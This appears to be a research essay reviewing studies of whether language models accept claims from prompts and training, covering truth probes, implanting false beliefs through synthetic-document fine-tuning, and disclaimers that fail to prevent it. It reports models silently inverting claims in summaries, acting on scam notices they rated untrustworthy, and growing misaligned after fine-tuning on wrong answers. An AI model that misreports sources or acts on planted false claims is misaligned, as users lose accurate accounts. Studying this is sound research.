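A probe might distinguish implanted claims from old ones even if the model accepts both. A person might remember which of her beliefs came from school and which from last week's newspaper, and accept them all. The implanted true claims were meant to keep the probe from simply detecting synthetic documents, but they may not have been enough. Words that express surprise were more common in the documents than in ordinary web text, and part of the probe's direction seemed to respond to how normal or unusual a statement sounded. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios. This could mean that the model stores the claims as suppositions,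 as a follower of Descartes might argue, or only that the probe responds to both hypotheticals and surprising facts because both are unusual.

### Reading the word "false"

A truth probe reduces thousands of activation values to one number. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, turns them into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it for each layer ℓ by an average:

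J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

The derivative ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ measures how much the last layer's activations change when those in layer ℓ change slightly. J_ℓ is the average of this derivative over a thousand texts and over the current and later positions in each. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ expresses it in the last layer's terms, and the model's normal final step then converts the result into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

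This could help detect a model that is playing a role. When a Claude model speaks as another character, the lens picks up signs that the model is treating its own words as fictional. But the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that the averaged derivative is only a linear approximation of what the remaining layers do.

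Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the lens to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. They developed the measure for an experiment in which a tag in the prompt marks a claim as fact, but they also applied it to ordinary fine-tuning. In the original model, these words appeared far more strongly when the text was based on a false claim than when it wasn't. In a model fine-tuned on synthetic documents, they appeared for other false claims but not for the one it was trained on.

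The absence of "false" is weaker evidence than its presence, because a model that was neutral about a claim wouldn't show the word either. The lens also can't easily settle whether acceptance comes before rejection. If "false" appeared only after several layers, the result would fit both Gilbert's view and Descartes's. Support for Gilbert's view would require a positive sign of acceptance in the earlier layers, where the lens works worst.

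### Familiar and unfamiliar claims

The kind of claim used in an experiment can also affect what a model says about other claims. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 models lists of 100 statements that were neither true nor false in the real world. Some came from well-known fiction (Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean), and others were about invented things (Norminsk is in Jamoates). The models then had to say whether an ordinary true statement was true, false or neither.

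Of the real facts about cities that the typical model had called true, it no longer called about half true after reading invented statements about cities (51% or 53%, depending on how the researchers built the invented names). After familiar fiction, the share was 17% to 27%. Not every change was a mistake, because some models stopped calling "A violin is a string" true, and that supposedly true statement is false.

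Dies and colleagues also report that truth is much more stable inside the models, with at most 8% of true statements changing classification. But they got this figure by relabelling the made-up statements as true and retraining the probe, without changing what the model read. The result shows that true statements remain easy to separate in the activations, but not that a model goes on accepting them while it reads nonsense.

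The results for prompts suggest a risk in repeating Gilbert's Hopi experiment on a language model. A list of invented words may make the model's answers less stable overall, and the experimenter could mistake this for a change in what the model accepts. Asking the model about familiar facts on the same subject would show whether that had happened.

### A minimal set of tests

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts Slocum and colleagues' tests and adds more direct questions, along with a check on whether a model applies an implanted belief when it judges examples of its own behaviour. To decide between the three views, researchers would also need to test the source of the claim and the order of events. A minimal set could be quite short, as long as they used the same claims in prompts and in training:

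1. Ask about the claim in several wordings and allow "I don't know" as an answer. Include claims with a disclaimer, claims that the text confirms and claims that it leaves open.
2. Set tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it, both with and without room to reason first.
3. Challenge the model's answer, and compare how often it gives way with how often it gives up equally familiar truths.
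4. Take readings with a truth probe and the Jacobian lens at several layers. Refit the probe after any fine-tuning, because training can turn the direction that separates true from false.
5. Ask where the claim came from and whether the source was reliable. Then remind the model of the disclaimer and repeat the tasks.

The acceptance-first view would gain support if the model relied in the tasks on claims that the text leaves open, and even on claims with a disclaimer, when it had no room to reason, but not when it did. In both cases, it should rely on claims that the text confirms. A brief rise in a probe reading would not be enough, since the probe may respond to claims that the model represents but does not accept.

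The best evidence for the understanding-first view would be a model that can explain the claim, reason from it and say who made it, but never relies on it in its work, even when it has no room to reason. It would also support the view if the model answered "I don't know" when asked about claims the text leaves open, and behaved as if it didn't know.

On the memory account, a model accepts a claim because it has forgotten the disclaimer that came with it. If so, the model should reject the claim while the disclaimer is in its prompt, accept it after training on the same text, and be unable to say that the text included a disclaimer. Reminding the model of the disclaimer should then make it reject the claim again. If the model can report the disclaimer without help and still relies on the claim, forgetting is not the explanation.

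## Claims a model reads in its prompt

A model that reads in its prompt that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will often go along with the claim, but it may just be answering in the terms of the text, as someone does when answering questions about a novel. Whether it names the source of the claim is one clue. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts into Qwen3-8B's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a user's first message. When the model, with no extra training, used such a fact in an answer, it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it presented the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

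Models are more likely to go along with a falsehood when a question takes it for granted than when the prompt states it openly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood in five framings. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model repeated the falsehood in 3 of 25 cases. When the question presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, such as the number of inhabitants of "London, capital of France", the model answered as if it were true in 18 of 25. Yet in 25 of the 29 errors that they could examine, the researchers could still read the true answer from the model's activations. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

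Whether a model objects to a false statement also depends on what the user wants. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in five languages. Most objected less often when a student or professor wanted reading material on the statement than when a user asked whether it was true, though the difference was small for two Qwen models. The models also objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend. This could mean that they consider the source before accepting a claim, or only that they respond more politely to authority. Either way, a missing objection is poor evidence of acceptance, because the same model would often have rejected the statement if asked about it directly.

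### A conversation about chakras

Longer conversations can change a model's internal representations as well as its wording. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained truth probes on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and tracked the probes' readings from turn to turn. They used yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. The model processed each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its reply and once with "No", and the researchers recorded its activations on that word. This let them see how the model represents an answer it would not have chosen.

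They summarised the readings in a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here *qᵢ* is a question, *aᵢ⁺* is its correct answer, *aᵢ⁻* is its incorrect answer, and φ is the probe's raw score, *w·h* + *b*, before σ turns it into a probability. Take the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" If the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now rates the wrong answer as truer. Because the margin subtracts one score from the other, *b* cancels out, and a conversation that lowered every answer's score by the same amount would leave the margin unchanged.

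Lampinen and colleagues first checked whether the probe measured truth. They told Gemma that it was opposite day, asked it to give the opposite of the real answer to every question, and added two examples. Gemma's accuracy on general science questions fell from 99% to 11.8%, as the instructions required, but the margin also turned negative. The model was following instructions and is unlikely to have accepted that, for example, sound travels through a vacuum. The probe had probably learned which answer was appropriate, which in ordinary conversations is nearly always the true one. The researchers therefore refitted it on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that marked the same answers as true in both.

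They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had produced them, although it had not. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and ends by calling itself a god. The table gives Gemma's accuracy on several sets of questions.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
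|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The refitted probe's margin for general facts also stayed about the same, while its margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. The set of chakra questions was probably small, since 77.8% could be 7 right answers out of 9 or 14 out of 18, but a fall to zero is still hard to attribute to chance. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal. The 4-billion version hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of earlier turns.

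If the probe measures acceptance, Gemma came to accept a set of false claims about chakras within one conversation, without any change to its weights. But the script presented those claims as Gemma's own assertions, not as information from someone else.

### A role or a change of mind

Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. In one test, the user asked for a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and the model's turn contained the story. Questions about such a civilisation then produced almost the same margin as before. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma shifted the margin somewhat more.

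The model had to represent the claims in these stories in some detail to process them, so the stories are fairly good evidence that it doesn't accept a claim just by processing it. A defender of the acceptance-first view can reply that the user's request had already marked everything that followed as fiction, which let the model reject it at once. If so, the model would differ from Gilbert's participants, who did no better when the label came before the face.

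Lampinen and colleagues think that Gemma was playing a role in the conversations. They had a large model write a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed the script, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. In another test, they added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin moved considerably towards the correct answers but did not become positive. The results were also similar whether Gemma had held the consciousness conversation itself or the researchers had replayed someone else's.

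Role-play explains better than a real change of mind why the stories barely affected Gemma, because the user had asked Gemma to write the story, not to act as if it were true. A real change of mind could also explain much of the other behavior, since a very suggestible person might agree with each speaker in turn and give up a belief as soon as anybody mentioned an evaluation. But a good story should have affected such a person too.

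The general questions can't show whether the model believes the claim or is playing a role, since a sincere believer in chakras also knows that sound needs a medium. A better test would use a task that depends on the claim but gives the character no reason to speak. For example, later in the same conversation, a researcher could ask the model to check the facts in a hospital leaflet and see whether it leaves a statement about blocked chakras uncorrected. If it does, and also treats the claim as true in other tasks, then on a dispositional account the role is hard to distinguish from a belief that lasts as long as the conversation.

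The result is a problem for truth probes under either explanation. Lampinen and colleagues had built their probe to withstand opposite day, but one conversation still reversed it. The probe may detect what is true from the speaker's point of view. A related experiment also suggests that these directions change their meaning. The researchers pushed Gemma's activations along a direction that normally makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no", although this did not happen after the consciousness conversation.

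The experiments cover only a few conversations, and the readings come from the answer word, after the model has processed the question. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself might prompt the model to take on the role. When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama to speak as a historical figure, its truth readings changed much less. Telling a model to play a part may have less influence than a conversation in which it has apparently been playing that part for several turns.

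### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

If a model acted on a claim without being asked to, that would be better evidence of acceptance than its answers. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what models do with 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Some notices asked for payments or login details, and others announced changes to schedules, locations or procedures. Five models first rated how credible each notice was from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools, for instance by making a payment or changing a calendar. In another version, the researchers left out the rating.

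| Model | Acted on notices it had rated 3 or lower | Acted on all false notices, after rating them | Acted on all false notices, without rating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67% | 72% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27% | 29% | 48% |

These models resemble Mandelbaum's Fred, who denies that he has a beer gut but keeps buying baggy shirts. A defender of the acceptance-first view might conclude that the low rating is only a surface judgment and that the action shows what the model has accepted. The last two columns seem to support this argument, because the share of notices the models acted on was, on average, 15 percentage points higher when they had not assessed the notices first.

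The models complied mostly because the user told them to act. When users only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. For notices that the models had rated 3 or lower for credibility, harmful actions fell from 67% to 27%. Actions on genuine notices declined by about as much, so the change in wording affected how readily the models acted in general. When the researchers rewrote notices to look more like scams, credibility ratings dropped by almost a full point, but harmful actions dropped by less than 5 percentage points.

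Rating a notice first reduced harmful actions by 27 points for requests for money or login details, but by only 7 points for notices about schedules and procedures. Asking about credibility may simply remind a model that scams exist. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused all the requests for payments and login details, yet it acted on 48% of the notices about schedules and procedures, which it had rated 1.7 on average. It had no way to check whether a meeting had moved, and a user who asks an assistant to update a calendar may well know more than the assistant.

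Even without a direct request, about a quarter of the distrusted notices still led to action, which is harder to explain as obedience. A short warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, by 8 to 21 points. It cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. So a warning that reduces harmful actions may do so by making a model reluctant to act at all, instead of helping it separate what it accepts from what it has only read.

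### Changing a claim instead of reporting it

Models also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a claim when their job is only to report it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for their main claim, which agreed with what models generally hold in one version and contradicted it in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers had 22 models, counting different training stages of the same model separately, summarise every document. A summary was faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate disclaimer. They measured the difference:

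FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with the model − share when it conflicts

Every model summarized agreeing documents faithfully more often than conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries of about 99% of the agreeing documents and 67% of the conflicting ones. Larger models often had larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Llama 3.1 had a gap of 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion. There was almost no gap on politics, moral judgments about history and unsettled science, where the models had no firm view.

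Some unfaithful summaries mislead much more than others. When documents contained health misinformation or social bias, Claude Sonnet often refused to summarise them, so the user at least knows that something is wrong. Tulu 3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, more often reversed the claim without telling the reader. It did this with 6.2% of such documents before preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and with 46.9% afterwards. The share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the training pairs often mark a faithful summary of a harmful document as the worse answer.

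A model could also invert a claim because it misread it, as a hurried reader might miss a "not". An experiment on Gemma 3 27B makes this unlikely. At one layer, the activations for the two versions of a document differed mainly along a single direction. When the researchers removed the component along that direction, the model wrote faithful summaries in 11 of 12 cases where it had previously failed. Removing a component could not have restored the claim unless the model had already represented it.

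So a model can represent a false claim, reject it and let the rejection distort its account of what someone else wrote. This counts heavily against the idea that models accept whatever they read, and also against the expectation that a model can report a claim accurately while rejecting it. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason before it summarised widened its gap to 40.7 points. The model was already overriding nearly a third of the conflicting documents without written reasoning, which weakens the case a follower of Gilbert could make that the wider gap is a sign that rejection requires extra processing.

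The artificial documents probably exaggerate how often silent inversion happens. When asked directly, models gave unfaithful summaries of 37% to 46% of 328 real posts containing health misinformation, but they mostly weakened the claims, for instance by writing that the author "alleges" something. Only 2 of 4,592 responses silently inverted the claim. Telling models to be faithful helped most of the 15 that Zahraei and colleagues tested, but made 5 worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported false claims accurately and added a disclaimer. The instruction forbade adding any opinion, so the model could no longer report a claim and openly disagree with it.

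### Keeping track of whose claim it is

Models also tend to correct users' claims when asked to report what those users believe. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what percentage he believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, because the question is about his belief, but the model explains that the claim is a myth.

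*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability with 13,000 questions. Models correctly confirmed that a person held a false belief 54.4% of the time when the person was the speaker, who introduced it with "I believe", and 80.7% of the time when it was someone else. The published version covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the belief was someone else's, accuracy on false beliefs fell by 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones.

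The newer models had little trouble with Mary's beliefs, so they can represent a false claim as somebody's belief. More likely, they make mistakes about the user's beliefs because developers have trained them to correct users, and they do so even when the user only wants to know what he has just said. Zou thinks the problem is deeper, that the models lack any consistent picture of the user, and points out that models trained to reason still make these mistakes. All the models in the study are more than a year old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

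According to Nichols and Stich's theory of pretence, the human mind has a separate workspace for claims it doesn't accept. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes that language models instead use the same slot for what a character such as Mary believes and what is really the case, and keep the two apart by how they route information. A model could still represent a claim without accepting it, because the claim's effects would depend on its route through the model. But sharing a slot might make the two easier to mix up than storing them separately would.

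A person can also say a sentence without claiming that it is true. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. A speaker who is only reading "It is raining" aloud can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this in *Assertion and Belief* to test whether 12 models distinguish asserting a claim from merely uttering it. They asked the models whether such sentences made sense when a woman called Robin sincerely said them. Most models rated them as making less sense than ordinary sentences but more than contradictions, as people do. The researchers then described a class in which each student reads a sentence aloud from a worksheet and adds a comment. Robin reads, "The side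 gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that."

Models accepted the sentence more often in the classroom, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. The classroom setting had much less effect on acceptance of an ordinary sentence (6 and 15 points) or of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin wasn't reading from the worksheet (−4 and 10 points). The models were therefore responding mainly to whether Robin was reading the claim or asserting it.

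The models may still not reach their answers by thinking about Robin. Zheng and colleagues asked them what she would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in when she says one of Moore's sentences. The two sets of answers often conflicted. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Many models ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it" there, yet when they started from the sentence, the same models judged that she could well be in that situation. Reasoning made such conflicts more common, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in most of their reasoning. They seem to recall a rule about a famous paradox. Recalling that rule doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the sentences in its own prompt as things it has merely read.

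### Memory effects while the text is still there

A model can also misidentify whether a claim came from the user or from itself. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six Gemma and Llama models a task that psychologists use to study source monitoring. On some trials, the model read a pair of words and repeated the second one, while on others it read one word and generated a second to go with it. It then had to report whether it had been given the second word or had generated it.

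When the question came immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. In a second experiment, they went through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. Accuracy then averaged 66% for supplied words and 48% for the models' own words, where guessing would give 50%.

In conversations without feedback on each answer, accuracy was 76% for supplied words and 38% for the models' own. This gap doesn't mean that the models remembered supplied words better. A model that always answered "supplied" would score 100% and 0%, so a tendency towards that answer would produce a gap even if the model remembered nothing. Ranjan and colleagues separated this tendency from the ability to tell the sources apart, much as Nadarevic and Erdfelder did for guessing in people. Without feedback, most of the models could barely tell the sources apart, and only Llama 3.3 70B did clearly better.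 People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. The practical danger is that a model will treat something it made up as something the user told it.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether repeating a statement makes language models rate it as truer, as it does with people. Four models played social media users and read five news feeds of four posts each, with one post appearing in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. A larger rise in truth ratings than in the others would resemble the illusory truth effect, while a rise in all four might only mean that the models rate familiar statements higher on any scale. The table shows how far ratings of the repeated statement exceeded those of the new ones.

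| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma showed a sizeable effect that was strongest for truth. An earlier study by Griffin and colleagues found a truth-specific effect in an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 era, but GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change reliably. The experiment compared repeated statements with completely new ones, so it can't show whether five exposures matter more than one. The models were also playing social media users, so their ratings may have been predictions of how such a user would rate the statements. Arguments seem to influence at least some models more than repetition does. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a study by Geng and colleagues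 in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion.

These results look like human memory errors, but they can't have the same cause. A person who remembers a claim about shark cartilage but forgets that it came from a tabloid can't recover the source by thinking harder. A language model computes each new word with access to the activations for all the earlier text in its prompt. In Ranjan and colleagues' experiment, the record of who had supplied each word would normally still have been available when the question came, but the models failed to use it. The only likely exceptions are the longest conversations, which may have lost their opening turns because Ranjan and colleagues left the limit on input length at the software's default setting.

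When a model misjudges a claim in its prompt, a researcher can test it again, asking it to find and quote the passage where the claim first appears, along with any disclaimer, before it judges the claim. If the mistake disappears, the model had trouble finding the source, and the mistake can be explained without assuming that the model accepted the claim.

Something closer to human forgetting can happen when software replaces the early turns of a long conversation with a summary. The summary might keep the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but leave out that it came from a user's short story. Like the woman in the pharmacy, the model would then have the claim but no way to recover where it came from.

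## Claims a model is trained on

After training, a model no longer has access to the text, as it does with a prompt. Suppose the training text places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and adds that this is untrue. If the model learns the claim but not the warning, it will later tell people that the tower is in Rome.

Models can learn what documents say. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about invented events, and made them 5% of the text they used to train several Llama and Gemma models. The models got better at multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents. They improved least when the researchers trained them on plain lists of the same facts. A correct answer shows that a model has learned the content, but not that it accepts the content as true,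 just as someone who has read a detective novel can name the murderer without believing the story. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that the models may have partly learned what the fictional documents are like in general, instead of the individual facts.

### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning in the training text prevents acceptance by adding disclaimers to the documents they had used to implant false claims. The short disclaimer stated that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The longer one also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts.

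Both versions reduced acceptance of blatantly false claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but made little or no difference to more plausible ones. A more eye-catching label, marking the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Yet the models understood the disclaimers. When shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false.

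Before training, Llama rated most of the documents without a disclaimer as highly likely to be machine-written, often nearly as likely as those with one. Training on them still changed its answers. Afterwards, it rated documents about the implanted claim as more realistic than before, and in some cases as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The ratings may have risen because the documents agreed with what Llama now accepted, or just because they had become familiar.

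In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found the same failure in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Each document had strongly worded statements before and after it saying that nothing in it was true. The table gives the share of later answers in which the model treated the claims as false.

| Claims about | Trained on unmarked documents | Trained on documents marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics | 22% | 22% |
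| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

The model could not have known about the invented people beforehand, so it could only have learned from the disclaimers that they didn't exist. The 30% for the dentist is very uncertain (plus or minus 20 points), and the figures don't show that disclaimers made matters worse. The disclaimers also didn't help with the implausible claim about Sheeran's gold medal, so the protection that Slocum and colleagues found for blatant falsehoods may not extend to other models.

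Mayne and colleagues, who wrote the documents about Sheeran and the dentist for an earlier study, call this effect negation neglect. According to Penman, they also found it in behaviour. A model fine-tuned on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden engaged in the misconduct almost as often as one fine-tuned without the labels. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar result for code. Models trained on insecure code with warnings against using it wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when trained without the warnings and 16.7% before training. The warnings may have helped a little, but those percentages could come from as few as 30 tests each.

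### Sources and their credibility

Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite their training documents to test whether models, like careful readers, believe a well-known institute more readily than an anonymous blog. In one version, every person and institution was real and well known. Another used believable invented names, and a third removed all names and signs of authority. The models accepted the claims about equally in every version.

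Replacing technical terms in the documents with everyday language lowered the model's acceptance of the claims on some tests. The largest drop came on a test in which the model reads long, technical descriptions of the true and the false world and chooses the more likely one. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so their loss of authority may not have caused the drop.

An informal experiment by a LessWrong user, gabeorosan, suggests that some information about sources does affect whether a model accepts a claim. Flat denials were mostly ineffective in this experiment too. But acceptance fell significantly when added text of about the same length attributed the document to a known fiction writer or had a credible expert call it false. gabeorosan had expected models to learn better from framings that resemble what they saw in earlier training, as an author's name does. This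 result is compatible with that of Slocum and colleagues, because their rewriting changed who supported the claim but never had anyone dispute it.

### An instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues did find one way to keep the model from accepting a claim, and it worked for all kinds of claim. They fine-tuned the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt that described the false story, labeled it as false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt for testing, the model no longer gave the false answers.

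Fully preventing the model from accepting the plausible claims required both the conversation format and the instruction to pretend. Conversations with only a disclaimer protected the model against blatant falsehoods but not against other claims. An instruction to pretend at the top of an ordinary document had a larger effect, but the model still accepted the plausible claims to some extent.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training a model on pretence changes something like its capacity for role-play but not its honest answers. If so, a model can learn from a claim without accepting it, as the understanding-first view allows. But the model may have learned very little. Training changes a model's weights only to the extent that it predicts the text badly, and a chat model should predict the false answers well when its prompt contains the false story and an instruction to go along with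 it. To show that the model had learned the story, a researcher would have to ask it to pretend again without repeating the story, and check whether it could supply the details.

### A toy model of the failure

Simple arithmetic shows how a model could learn a claim from documents that all carry a disclaimer and then repeat it without one. The following is an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. Suppose that the model's log-odds of placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome are

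log-odds = a + b·tag

Here *tag* is 1 if the document carries a disclaimer and 0 if it doesn't. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. Log-odds of −4 mean about 2%, 0 means 50%, and +4 means about 98%. *a* is the model's general tendency to place the tower in Rome, and *b* is how much a disclaimer adds to it. Before training, *a* is −4 and *b* is 0.

We now train the model only on documents that place the tower in Rome and carry a disclaimer, until the log-odds for such documents reach +4. Each training step adjusts a number in proportion to how much a small change in it would improve the prediction. Raising *a* and raising *b* help equally in these documents, so each provides half of the required increase of 8 and rises by 4. In a conversation without a disclaimer, only *a* counts, and it is now 0.

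If the training data also includes documents that correctly place the tower in Paris and have no disclaimer, any rise in *a* makes the model worse at predicting them. If there are enough of these documents to hold *a* at −4, *b* has to rise by the full 8.

| Training | a | b | Probability of "Rome" with a disclaimer | Probability of "Rome" without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
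| Only false documents with a disclaimer | 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| The same, plus true documents without a disclaimer | −4 | 8 | 98% | 2% |

In the middle row, the training text always attaches a disclaimer when it places the tower in Rome. But it includes no examples of what the model should say when there is no disclaimer, so *a* can still rise. Slocum and colleagues' usual recipe has the same gap, because its unmarked web pages generally have nothing to do with the claim.

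The toy model also gives a reason why disclaimers might work better for blatant falsehoods. If *a* starts at −8, it ends at −2, and the probability without a disclaimer is 12%. If *a* starts at 0, as it might for a plausible claim, it ends at +2 and the probability is 88%. Without any disclaimers in training, the whole increase would have to come from *a*, and the probability would be 98% in every case. An instruction to pretend might work because a chat model already follows such instructions, which would make *b* large from the start. If *b* began at 6 and *a* at −4, the log-odds would need to rise by only 2, and *a* would end at −3, or 5%.

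The toy model describes only how likely a model is to write a claim, which is not the same as accepting it. It has two adjustable numbers, while a real model has billions, and it doesn't represent other facts, such as Rome being in Italy. The disclaimer also has no meaning in the toy model, so a label reading "this is true" would have the same effect.

Some of the arithmetic's predictions are also wrong. It predicts that a more conspicuous disclaimer should account for more of the change. If *tag* were 3 instead of 1, *b* would account for nine tenths of the rise and the probability without a disclaimer would be only 4%, yet the label about Makebelievistan didn't help. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer summarised the false story, which should have made the rest of the document easy to predict, much as the instruction to pretend did, but it didn't give the same protection. The arithmetic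 also predicts that a model that had reached the bottom row of the table should more or less stay there. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found a comparable state in a real model, where it respected the disclaimers, but that further fine-tuning eventually moved the model out of that state. Real training therefore seems to favour treating the claims as true more strongly than the arithmetic predicts.

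### Asserting a claim without accepting it

Fine-tuning can also make a model assert a claim that it doesn't seem to accept. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, which they had sorted into five levels of wrongness. In one set of examples, the mildest wrong answer to where one can see the Eiffel Tower was Madrid, a middling one was London, and the worst had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. (A language model did the grading, which may be why London counts as more wrong than Madrid.)

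The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models questions unrelated to the training data and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. After training on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when they answered freely, but in multiple-choice questions they still assigned more probability to the true answers.

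In a more realistic test, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome and produced false answers about each in two ways. For the "instructed-false" data, they told a model to answer according to the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive-false" data, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

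They used a truth probe to measure how far each fine-tuned model still favoured the truth:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

All the models trained on instructed-false data asserted the false outcome when asked about it. But in some of them the probe still favoured the true outcome, and those models were the most misaligned. Surviving belief, meaning how strongly the probe favoured the true outcome, had a correlation with misalignment of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 figure leaves out a fact about Pluto that caused more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. Immersive-false data usually brought surviving belief below zero, meaning that the probe favoured the false outcome, and it caused less misalignment than instructed-false data for 11 of the 12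 facts.

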